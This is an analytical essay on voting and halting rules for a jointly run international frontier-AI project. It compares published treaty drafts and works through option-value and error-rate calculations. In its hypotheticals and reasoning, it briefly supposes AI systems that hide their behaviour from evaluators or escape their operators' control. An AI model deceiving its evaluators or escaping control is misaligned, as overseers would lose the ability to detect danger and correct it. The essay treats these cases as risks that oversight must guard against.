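# Letting any member stop and requiring all to proceed: decision rules for a joint international AI project

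## The decision problem in a jointly run AI project

In a joint AI project, several states together own and oversee the building of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. These states have to settle who can stop the work and who has to agree before it goes further. Under one family of designs, any single member can order a halt, and the project builds a more capable system only if no member objects. The main argument for such a rule is that members can usually restart work they have stopped, but cannot always undo a step they have taken. The argument against it is that a group any member can stop may get little done, and that some members will demand concessions in return for their cooperation.

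### Why states might build AI together

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes such a project fairly concretely in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The governments of several countries would sponsor and meaningfully oversee the project. It would aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can.

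Forethought expects a shared project to limit any single country's power more than a project run by the United States alone, to have more legitimacy, and to lead more often to a formal deal on sharing the benefits. Pooled resources might also put it further ahead of competitors. A comfortable lead would let the project stop for a few months, which its members may feel unable to do in a close race. Forethought favours a joint project only tentatively, and lists as drawbacks bureaucracy, which could cause the project to fall behind or make incompetent decisions, and the difficulty of keeping secrets among more participants.

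Governments have so far talked more about dependence than about safety. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a Paris conference in December 2026 that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She said Europe must invest where its dependence is riskiest.

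The safety case is more prominent among researchers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want states to build the technical and legal means to stop AI development before they agree on whether to use them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction a likely result of the current course of AI development. They hope for a worldwide moratorium, which is much broader than a stop inside one project. But their reasoning also applies to a joint project, because states with no working way to stop cannot act on evidence of danger.

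As of early December 2026, no joint project is known to be operating. The nearest example is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a new laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will be a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). It is to work on frontier models and should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Whether EFAI becomes a joint project in the sense used here depends on how much ownership and oversight the seven states have, and a public-private venture does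 not guarantee that they will have either.

CERN, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory, is a more distant case. It signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions (Constantin, 2026, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*). The model would be a scientific instrument for one field, so the question of who may halt it is less pressing.

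### Five members and the decisions they face

There is no real project to observe, so this section uses a hypothetical one. Five states, A, B, C, D and E, have pooled their money and chips. A pays 40 percent of the budget, B 25 percent, C 15 percent, and D and E 10 percent each. They have built and approved one model. Their engineers now propose training a successor with ten times as much computing power.

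The members' first decision is whether to start that larger training run. This is a scaling step, a decision to train a more capable system than any they have approved so far. They have the least evidence for this decision because the system does not exist yet. They can do little more than test the current model and extrapolate.

Once a training run is under way, the members have to decide, probably several times, whether to continue. Training a large model can take months, and engineers save intermediate versions that evaluators can test. So a member that agreed in March may know something in May that would have changed its vote. By then the project has also spent a lot of money, which makes stopping harder to argue for.

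Once a model is finished, the members have to decide on its deployment, meaning who can use it and for what. They can give their own ministries access or sell access to companies, and they can later withdraw it in either case. They can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, but nobody can recall those once others have copied them.

At some point a member will want to tighten a limit, for instance by lowering the cap on computing power or adding a safety test that every new model must pass. The cautious member is then the one asking for a change. A voting rule that requires broad agreement protected caution when the members were deciding whether to start the run, but now it makes caution harder. If all five members must agree to lower the cap, one enthusiastic member can block the change.

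Finally, someone has to decide when a halt ends. Suppose D stopped the run over a worrying test result. A, B, C and E may think the engineers have fixed the problem, while D wants another round of tests. Unless the members agreed beforehand on what counts as fixed, they will argue about the standard and the evidence at the same time.

### The vocabulary of voting

The members could take each of these decisions under a different rule. The main terms, with the five states as examples, are these.

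| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | More than half of the members vote in favour. | A, B and C vote for the new run, D and E against. The run starts. |
| Weighted voting | Some members' votes count for more, here in proportion to what they pay. | A and C vote for the run, the other three against. It starts, by 55 votes to 45. |
| Unanimity | Every member votes in favour. | Four members vote for the run and E abstains. It does not start. |
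| Consensus | No member objects. | Four members vote for the run and E abstains. It starts. |
| Veto | One member can block a decision that the others support. | Four members vote for the run and E objects. Under consensus or unanimity, it does not start. |
| k-of-n rule | At least k of the n members must agree. | Under a 4-of-5 rule, E cannot block the run alone. D and E together can. |
| Single-member halt | One member's objection is enough to stop the work. | The run is half finished and D objects. It stops, though four members want to go on. |
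| Default | What happens if the members reach no decision. | Approval for the run expires on 30 June and the members cannot agree on an extension. If the default is to stop, the chips go idle on 1 July. If the default is to continue, training goes on. |

The difference between consensus and unanimity probably matters to governments. A state that has no objection to a scaling step but would rather not endorse it can stay silent under consensus, whereas its silence counts as a refusal under unanimity.

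Weighted voting can let one member decide alone. In Forethought's proposal, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to carry any question that needs only a simple majority. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) intends this. Its core idea is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the daily running to the United States, partly to avoid delays. Under a single-member halt, by contrast, E, with a tenth of the budget, can stop the run as easily as A can.

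A voting threshold means little unless the rule also specifies the default, which is what happens when members don't agree. Requiring all five members to agree is very cautious if the work stops without agreement, and very permissive if it continues.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose evaluators find that the half-trained successor sometimes hides what it is doing from them. D takes this as a warning, while the others think the test was faulty. If the system is dangerous and the run continues, the rule has let a dangerous scaling step through, which is a missed danger. If the system is safe and D's objection stops the run, the result is a needless halt.

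The fewer members it takes to stop the project, the fewer dangers it will miss and the more often it will halt needlessly. A missed danger may become obvious later, perhaps too late, but members may never discover that a halt was needless, because nobody finds out what the unfinished system would have done. This makes it hard for them to learn from experience whether they halt too often.

The usual reason for making it easier to stop than to proceed is that members can recover from a needless halt but perhaps not from a missed danger. After such a halt, the engineers load the last saved version and carry on, having lost some months and some money. If thieves have copied the weights or the system has escaped its operators' control, there may be no remedy. This asymmetry does not apply to every scaling step, because members can still delete a model that sits on a secure server and that nobody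 has stolen or released. It applies to steps that might make recovery impossible, and members may not know in advance which steps those are.

### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open in decisions about land and forests. The standard references are *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year.

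The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the argument with a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farmland. She knows what the farmland would earn, but not yet what the forest is worth. Clearing it is irreversible, but if she keeps it for one period, she learns its value and can still clear it. A valuable forest brings in 320 if she goes on keeping it and 140 if she clears it after the wait. An ordinary forest brings in 60 if kept and 140 if cleared. An owner who waits can therefore choose the better option in either case, and gets 320 or 140. In this example, clearing now is better than preserving the forest forever, but waiting is better than both. The extra value from being able to wait and learn is the quasi-option value.

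The same asymmetry holds when the irreversible mistake is a failure to act. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, considered a regulator deciding whether to control pollution in a lake, much as project members decide whether to call a halt. If she controls it now and later learns that the lake was never in danger, the polluters can resume, but if she does nothing and the lake dies, controls come too late.

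Suppose, using invented numbers, that the five members value the new run at 100 if the system is safe and −500 if it is dangerous, and put the chance of danger at 10 percent. Starting now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40, so they should vote yes if the choice is now or never. But suppose they can first halt for six months and run tests that would catch half of all dangerous systems without ever rejecting a safe one, and that the delay loses them 5. The chance of a disaster falls to 5 percent, and the plan is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 − 5 = 60. Waiting is therefore better than starting now, even though starting now has a positive expected value.

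More generally, under these assumptions, waiting beats starting now when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of danger, *L* the irreversible loss, *q* the chance that the halt reveals a danger that is really there, and *c* the cost of the delay. In the example the left side is 25, so the members should accept any delay that costs less than that. If *q* is zero they should not accept even a cheap one. The OECD makes the same point in words: when delay cannot resolve the ignorance, there is nothing to gain from it.

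Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, summarise the 1974 result as covering all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to start a run, and say it can favour delay even when waiting has drawbacks. Economists have disagreed about choices of degree, such as how large a run to allow. Several earlier papers found that the prospect of learning does not reliably make the best first step more cautious. Narain and colleagues argue that it usually does, and that the genuine exceptions are rather special.

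### Lost time can be irreversible too

One reply is that *c* may be large and that some of it is permanent. The OECD raises this point about climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids wasted spending but lets warming continue, so acting and waiting each have irreversible effects.

The most detailed recent treatment for AI is Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of operating existing models. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues. The leader also faces a deadline, because a rival could catch up during a pause and the lead may never be regained. Gan uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that catching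 up would take about a year if the leader stopped.

By Gan's estimates, the project could have little room to meet both the risk cap and the deadline. In the main scenario, a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the monthly risk of catastrophe. Getting the final model under a cap of roughly 1 percent a month takes at least 17.2 months of that work, and the deadline leaves 30 months for everything, including the 18 that development takes at full speed. The project can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the structure seems right. *q* is close to zero for a halt during which nobody does safety research or testing,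 and *c* may jump if a halt outlasts the project's lead.

So the option-value argument gives good support to short halts that produce information, and weaker support to open-ended ones. But Arrow and Fisher's landowner is one person with one set of interests, whereas the project has five members with different interests. Waiting can be valuable, but that justifies letting any one member make the others wait only if a lone objector often knows or sees something the other four have missed, or if needless halts do little enough harm to be tolerable.

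The main objections to the single-member halt are all objections to that step. The project may be paralysed, as the UN Security Council often is, because any of five governments can stop it and all five will seldom be satisfied at once. A member may halt work it believes is safe, then offer to lift the halt in exchange for an unrelated concession, such as one on trade. In an emergency caused by a model already in use, stopping the next training run would not contain the danger, and a body that needs every member's consent to act may act too late.

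## How existing drafts divide the power to stop and the power to proceed

No draft published so far seems to contain the whole rule, under which any one member can halt the work and a scaling step goes ahead only if no member objects. Several contain parts of it. A treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) requires two states to approve large training runs in writing, and Forethought would give nine states access to kill switches. In other drafts the voting rule is vague or missing. A draft can also set strict rules for starting a run and lenient ones for stopping it, so anyone who borrows a clause has to check which decision it covers.

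### Two signatures before a run can start

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest legal text, with fifteen articles and commentary. Its purpose is almost the reverse of a joint project's, since member states would stop everyone, themselves included, from building AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. But they would still allow some training, so they need a rule for approving it.

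That rule depends on how much computation a training run uses, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Anyone may train a model below 10²² FLOP without asking permission. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach that level. The agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP unless its technical agency grants an exception for a use such as medical technology. Between these limits, the developer's government must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the computation in advance. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then be on site and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or ask for changes.

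Because the approval has to be in writing, this is a unanimity rule with two voters. Nothing else in the drafts comes as close to a strict rule for proceeding.

An Executive Council sits above the inspectors and would at first consist of the United States and China. It acts by consensus, so either member can block a proposal or an amendment. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend review conferences, but they cannot vote. Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. They also mention the danger that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience people for little benefit. Consensus addresses both problems by making every change hard, but this also makes the negotiators' mistakes hard to correct. If they set the ceiling too high, either country can block lowering it, subject only to a 30-day emergency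 power.

The power to stop a training run is limited. An expert agency called the Coalition Technical Body monitors approved runs, and the developer's government must give it saved versions of the model on request. If the agency sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause that lasts until it considers the run safe. But each Council member can veto the agency's decisions, and the commentary confirms that this includes rapid decisions. Read literally, the veto covers pause orders, so China could apparently cancel a pause on a run in China, and the United States could do the same for a run of its own. The article on training requires the inspectors' approval before a run starts but has no procedure for withdrawing it later.

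So either country can prevent a run from starting, neither can clearly halt one on its own, and either can overturn a pause ordered by the agency. This may be an oversight, and it could be fixed by adding a sentence that lets a pause order stand unless both Council members vote to lift it. As written, though, the text is a poor model for a rule that lets any single member halt a run.

Inspections have a similar problem. The Council must agree by consensus before inspectors can visit a suspicious site at short notice, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. As with the cap on computing power in the five-state example, this rule works against the cautious member.

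The draft does give a single state one clear power to stop the work. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, any party may take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. These are a last resort, and the Council reviews them afterwards. Scher and colleagues defend putting this in writing, arguing that deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. Partners in a shared project would presumably want a halting clause so that nobody has to consider such measures.

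Scher and colleagues chose two countries because most frontier development happens there and no agreement could work without both. They allow for a larger Council, but write that the agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties have to consent to changes. Their support for consensus may therefore not extend to five or ten members, since they kept the number of possible objectors as low as they could.

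### One state with the votes, nine with the switches

Forethought calls its proposal "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. It has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members vote in proportion to the shares they own. The United States holds 52 percent, enough for the simple majority that most decisions need, and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Another 10 percent is for countries in good standing, roughly those that agree not to train frontier models themselves, and later members can buy the remaining 23 percent. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote.

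Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Any four founders can therefore block a major decision, however few votes they hold. The United States, unlike any other founder, can block one alone, because the others never hold more than 48 percent of the votes between them.

The major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the principles that govern its behaviour. In the plain-English treaty text that accompanies the proposal, they also include choosing the company that does the work and amending the treaty. Neither list includes larger training runs, so these would fall under the ordinary rule, and the United States could approve them even if every other member objected.

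However, the project would have to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety commitments that govern how it develops more capable models, and members with two-thirds of the votes would have to agree on that policy. The allies might therefore have a say in the general conditions for scaling up, though not in each step. The policy would bind the majority fairly tightly if it named the tests a model must pass, but if it only asked for "appropriate" safeguards, the United States would decide what is appropriate.

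So the voting rule makes stopping no easier than proceeding, since a majority that can start a run can also keep it going. Stopping would be easier because of kill switches in the project's data centres, which the leaders of every founding member could access. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, who could unlock them only if two-thirds agreed. Four founders could then keep a finished model locked even if the other five wanted to use it.

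Forethought proposes both measures to guard against American defection, in which the United States would take full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. This purpose differs from stopping a run because of a bad test result, and the difference probably affects what the United States would accept. It might tolerate a switch that nobody expects to use except during an attempted takeover. If New Zealand could use the same switch to stop an ordinary training run, the United States would in effect have accepted a veto that the voting rule was meant to avoid.

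The proposal gives all the founders access to the switches without specifying whether one of them can act alone, or whether a switch affects every data centre or only some. The treaty text omits both the switches and the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. Without that requirement, if only the founders held voting shares at first, the United States would have 52 of the founders' 67 percent, or 78 percent of the votes cast, and could take even major decisions alone. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress, and negotiators would have to fill these gaps before anyone could tell whether it lets a single member stop the project.

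### How Intelsat and CERN really vote

The original Intelsat shows that allies will accept a dominant member if they have some protection. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1 percent of the votes, because votes were allocated by expected use and it had the most international telephone traffic. Its share could fall as new members joined, but not below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so the United States needed the support of at least some Europeans.

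For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not block it permanently.

If the five-state project used this rule, with A in the American role, A would need another 12.5 percent to approve a training run. C's 15 percent would be enough, but D's 10 percent would not. After 60 days without a decision, D's support would be enough, and A could ignore B, C and E. This breaks the deadlock, but it always favours going ahead. That made sense for a satellite system, where delay was costly and a launch posed little danger. Members who worry more about missed dangers than needless halts would not want the threshold for a scaling step to fall just because they had argued for two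 months.

In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The voting thresholds may still have mattered, because people bargain differently when they know who would win a vote. But Intelsat's history includes few cases that show what happens when a dominant member and its allies seriously disagree.

The American majority was also temporary. The 1964 agreements committed the members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent. The United States accepted this because it cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite. AI partners might strike a similar bargain, but it could be bad for the smaller ones. An ally that accepts a weak vote now in exchange for a stronger one in nine years may get the stronger vote only after the most important scaling steps. Forethought adds that the United States may be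 less willing to make this trade if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

CERN, the other body that people often cite, gives its members no general veto. Each member state has one vote in the CERN Council, and most decisions need only a simple majority. Germany paid about 20 percent of the members' contributions in 2022 and had the same single vote as the smallest contributor. Some decisions, such as admitting a new member, require unanimity. On other matters, delegates usually try to get close to unanimity before they decide, so a lone objector can expect a hearing. This habit is probably why some people believe that each member has a veto.

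CERN's safety rules can halt work without a vote. If monitoring shows that people have been exposed to more than the permitted amount of certain hazardous substances, such as benzene or lead, the research group must stop work immediately until protective measures are in place. This rule concerns the health of people in the laboratory, and a benzene reading is much easier to interpret than a test of whether an AI system is deceiving its evaluators. Still, an AI project could use the same method for whatever it can measure well. Members would agree on a limit beforehand, and work would stop if a reading exceeded it, without anyone having to object.

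### A "CERN for AI" that votes differently from CERN

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its members would initially be European states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, each with a representative on a governing board. Unlike CERN, it would require a weighted supermajority for major decisions, with votes that could depend partly on how much each country invests. The chapter on governance does not give a percentage for the supermajority.

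Unlike Forethought, they explicitly give the members a say over scaling. Independent experts on a Scaling and Deployment Board would make recommendations, and the governments' representatives would have to approve significant decisions to scale up or release a model. This clause is the better starting point for a project that wants its members to vote on every scaling step, although "significant" would need a definition. A definition based on computing power would be easy to apply but might miss a small training run that produces a much more capable model.

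The governance chapter gives no single member the power to halt a run, apparently because such a power would bring politics into daily operations. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that governments will meddle, for instance by steering money towards programmes that benefit their own industries, so they would confine the representatives to strategy and leave daily operations to an executive director. But they also think the board should consist of politicians rather than scientists, since governments will try to influence such an institution anyway and should do so openly.

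The institution would adopt a Responsible Governance Plan, which leaves room for stronger checks later. The plan sets out in advance what additional oversight applies once AI systems reach certain capabilities, even if that oversight makes the institution less efficient. It could include a halting power, with each member gaining the right to stop the work only when a model crossed an agreed capability threshold. This might make the power easier to accept at the founding, when governments are thinking about money and speed. But members would have to notice that a model had crossed the threshold, and those who wanted to continue would have a reason to dispute it.

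### Halts by a minority, and drafts without a vote

Some drafts set the threshold for a halt between one member and a majority. Advocates of multi-sovereign deterrence want one international organisation to control most of the world's advanced AI chips, while the member states keep off-switches for its data centres that a minority of them could use together. The suggested threshold is around 30 percent. In the five-state project, D could not stop the run alone, but D and E could stop it together.

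The argument for letting a minority stop the project is that a low threshold prevents a group of states from shielding dangerous work, while requiring more than one state makes the switch harder to abuse. This addresses the worry about members who halt work to extract concessions, because D would need an accomplice, but it also means that a lone objector who is right could not stop the work. The figure is an illustration, and the advocates would consider a threshold above one half, which would make stopping no easier than proceeding. They also leave missile strikes on data centres, built far from cities for that reason, as a last resort against a captured or rogue organisation for states that have the means. A state acting alone therefore has to use force, as in the MIRI draft.

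The same scheme treats punishment differently from halting. The organisation could restrict a misbehaving member's access to its models or chips, but heavier penalties would need the agreement of more members. This distinction seems sensible for any joint project, because a halt stops everyone's work equally, while a penalty singles out one member and could be used by a small group against a rival.

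An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), relies instead on a strong default in favour of stopping. A single, highly secure laboratory would be allowed to build advanced AI, with a moratorium for everyone else. It would first try to build safe equivalents of existing models and then expand their capabilities slowly. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. However, the proposal has no voting rule and no designated person or body to judge whether a proof is good enough. Members who disagreed about the proof would face the same problem that D and the others had over the worrying test result. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately left political feasibility aside, and their paper is now mainly of historical interest.

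*A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, also starts with a stop. It would prohibit superintelligence for roughly twenty years while states build international oversight. Once work has stopped, it matters less who can stop it than who can allow it to resume.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes no voting or halting rule and leaves such choices to the founding members. (Its first author is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not the David Abecassis who worked on the MIRI draft.) Its only advice on decision-making is that member states should oversee leaders who have considerable freedom, and that decisions should be made quickly, without the lengthy consensus processes that have hampered some earlier multinational projects. It gives no details of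 those delays, so this is informed opinion rather than evidence against consensus. The advice does show that people who want a joint project may regard a slow one as a failure.

### The clauses side by side

Only Intelsat and CERN have operated under their rules; the other rows describe proposals. Neither Intelsat nor CERN was building something its members feared might escape their control.

| Design | Who can stop | Who must agree to proceed | Who decides the rest |
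| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Before a run, the United States or China by refusing approval. During a run, the technical agency, subject to either country's veto. | Both countries' inspectors, in writing, for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. | The technical agency, subject to either country's veto. The Council by consensus. |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | All nine founders have access to kill switches. Whether one can act alone is open. | For a larger run, a simple majority, so the United States alone. For deployment or release, two-thirds of votes and of founders. | The United States, through its 52 percent. |
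| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | No single member has an explicit power. | The members' board, probably by weighted supermajority. | The executive director and staff. |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent. | The international organisation, unless a large enough minority votes for a pause. | The organisation's executive, under checks by member states. |
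| Multinational AGI Consortium (Hausenloy and colleagues) | The consortium stops if it cannot prove safety. No voting rule. | No voting rule. | No voting rule. |
| Oxford blueprint (Abecassis and colleagues) | No rule. | No rule. | Appointed leaders, under member oversight. |
| Intelsat, 1964 (Forethought) | The United States could block any decision. Allies could block important ones together. | The United States plus 12.5 percent of votes, or 8.5 percent for some decisions after 60 days. | The United States, by simple majority. |
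| CERN | No member alone in most matters. Some safety limits stop work automatically. | Usually a simple majority, with one vote per state. | The director-general runs the laboratory. |

### Who has to join, and whom they fear

The drafts differ partly because their writers disagree about how dangerous AI is, but more because they have different states in mind, both as members to persuade and as threats to guard against. Forethought, for example, takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, but its draft still lets one country approve larger training runs.

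Forethought's proposal gives the United States a majority of the votes because it could probably build AGI without its allies and so needs a reason to join. The United States is also the member most able to seize the results, so the proposal includes switches and divided weights that let the other members deny it those results. It would control almost everything else. The United States may not accept this limit, but Forethought argues that the demands on it would be fairly modest and that other countries would have more leverage than they appear to have today, partly because some of them supply essential equipment for making chips.

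Scher and colleagues have to persuade two rivals that do not trust each other. Neither would accept a system that the other could control, so each gets a veto and keeps its own intelligence effort to check on the other. Scher and colleagues most fear that somebody, anywhere, will build superintelligence, so they can tolerate a deadlock in the Council as long as the ban stays in force while the two sides argue. A deadlock would be much less tolerable in a joint project that had rivals outside it and money at stake.

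Abecassis and colleagues address middle-sized states that fear depending on the United States and China. By the paper's figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. A foreign supplier could degrade its service or cut it off. States that join a partnership to escape that danger may not want to give each partner the power to shut off the service too. They might accept a halt on training new models more readily than one that also shuts down the models their hospitals and ministries already use, so a designer could let each partner stop training but not shut down models in use.

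Copying a clause into a project with different members is therefore risky. The 52 percent share makes sense for a country that could otherwise proceed alone, and the Oxford group has no such country. The two-inspector rule reassures Washington and Beijing but gives a third member no say. A single-member halt should be easiest to agree on among states of similar strength, none of which could reach the frontier alone, because each gives up less by accepting it and gains protection from the others. The hardest member to persuade is one that supplies most of the chips. In the five-state project, A pays 40 percent of the budget, and its willingness to let E stop the run will depend largely on whether A could build the next model without the other four.

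## Choosing how many members it takes to stop and to proceed

The drafts set thresholds of two states, two-thirds or 30 percent, mostly without working out how often each would go wrong. A rough calculation for the five-state project favours the single-member halt less than the option-value argument might suggest. On plausible numbers, requiring two objections to halt the project often works better, unless halts do very little harm.

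### Counting the errors

Assume that each of the five members examines a proposed scaling step. If the step is dangerous, each member objects with probability 0.7. If it is safe, each still objects with probability 0.1, perhaps because of a faulty test. These figures are invented, but they describe fairly good judges. The members also judge independently, so D's mistakes have no connection with E's, and they object only when they see a danger. (Members who halt out of self-interest are a separate problem.)

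If one objection is enough to stop the step, a danger gets through only when all five members miss it, which has probability 0.3⁵ = 0.0024. A safe step goes ahead only when no member objects, which has probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the rule halts 41 percent of safe steps.

If stopping takes two objections, a danger also gets through when exactly one member objects. Any of the five could be that member, so this adds 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ = 0.028 to the chance of a missed danger. But the rule no longer halts a safe step when exactly one member objects, so the chance of a needless halt falls by 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.328. The same reasoning gives the figures for three objections.

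| Objections that stop a step | Dangerous steps missed | Safe steps halted | Errors in 1,000 steps, if 50 are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.24% | 41% | 0.1 missed dangers, 389 needless halts |
| Two | 3.1% | 8.1% | 1.5 missed dangers, 77 needless halts |
| Three | 16.3% | 0.9% | 8.2 missed dangers, 8 needless halts |

To choose between these rules, the members have to decide how much worse a missed danger is than a needless halt. The one-objection and two-objection rules give different results only when exactly one member objects. If 5 percent of steps are dangerous, exactly one member objects to about 312 safe steps and 1.4 dangerous ones in every thousand. A lone objector is therefore wrong about 220 times for each time it is right, so the one-objection rule is better only if a missed danger is more than about 220 times as bad as a needless halt. Exactly two members object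 to about 69 safe steps and 6.6 dangerous ones, so requiring two objections is better than requiring three if a missed danger is more than about 10 times as bad as a needless halt.

In general, stopping at *k* objections is better than waiting for one more when

*L*/*c* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*b*/*a*)ᵏ × ((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here *L* is the loss from a missed danger, *c* is the loss from a needless halt, *p* is the share of steps that are dangerous, and *n* is the number of members. A member objects to a dangerous step with probability *a* and to a safe one with probability *b*. For a single objection among five members, the right side is 19 × 1/7 × 81, or about 220. The objection multiplies the odds of danger by seven, but each silence divides them by three, so the four silences together divide them by 81. If only D objects, the chance that the step is dangerous is about 0.45 percent,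 lower than the 5 percent the members started with.

The break-even ratio depends heavily on how common dangerous steps are. It is about 1,150 if 1 percent of steps are dangerous and about 46 if 20 percent are. In the earlier example of a six-month halt, a disaster cost 500 and the delay cost 5, a ratio of 100. The chance of danger was 10 percent, for which the break-even ratio is 104, so the two rules perform almost equally well. If the halt lasted two weeks and cost a thirteenth as much, the ratio would be 1,300 and letting a single member halt the project would be clearly better, as long as two weeks were enough to find out whether the objector was right. Negotiators should therefore decide the number of objections needed for a halt and its length together.

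People who expect a missed danger to kill everyone, as Barnett and Scher might, will put the ratio far above 220 and want any single member to be able to halt the project, even if delays do a lot of harm. But if a halt lets a less careful rival take the lead, the ratio could be much smaller than it first appears.

If any one member can stop a step, adding members makes the project halt many more safe steps. With fifteen members of the same quality, at least one objects to 79 percent of safe steps. But a larger membership can also reduce errors if the threshold is higher. If it takes five of the fifteen to stop a step, the project misses 0.07 percent of dangers and halts 1.3 percent of safe steps. Both rates are lower than those for five members under any rule in the table that halts on one or two objections. A project that expects to grow should therefore write the threshold as a share of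 the membership. The 30 percent suggested for multi-sovereign deterrence would mean five members out of fifteen.

### Members who rely on the same evidence

Five governments may not form independent opinions. They may all read the same test report, or hire evaluators who trained together and use the same methods.

Suppose that half the time all five members vote alike because they rely on one shared evaluation, which is as accurate as a single member. The rest of the time they judge independently. The single-member halt then misses 15 percent of dangers instead of 0.24 percent, and the two-objection rule misses 17 percent. The break-even ratio is still 220, because the two rules differ only when one member objects alone, but most of the benefit of having five judges is lost and cannot be recovered by changing the threshold. Paying for separate evaluators would probably improve safety more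 than lowering the threshold.

Another kind of correlation strengthens the case for letting one member stop the project. Some dangers are obvious and others subtle, so members tend to catch the same ones and miss the same ones. Suppose half of all dangerous steps are obvious and half are subtle, and each member objects to an obvious danger with probability 0.95 and to a subtle one with probability 0.45. The average is still 0.7, but the single-member halt now misses 2.5 percent of dangers, compared with 12.8 percent if stopping takes two objections. The break-even ratio falls from 220 to about 60. This pattern is arguably more realistic for AI, because a system that hides its behaviour from evaluators is hard for every member to detect.

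Agreement can also come from pressure. According to tradition, the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* offers a rationale for this rule. If someone may have captured the court, a unanimous verdict is weak evidence, because it looks much like the verdict a captured court would give. An AI project could hardly reject every step that all its members support. But if B, C, D and E all depend on A for chips, their unanimous approval is less reassuring than the figure of 0.24 percent suggests.

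### Earlier versions of the trade-off

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a similar trade-off for constitutions in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). As a rule requires more people to agree, the harm that a decision can do to those who lose the vote falls, and reaches zero at unanimity. But reaching a decision takes more effort, because each additional person takes time to persuade and may bargain. They recommend choosing the number that minimizes the sum of this harm and effort, which will differ between kinds of decision. The error table leaves out the effort of bargaining, which would further weaken the case for consensus.

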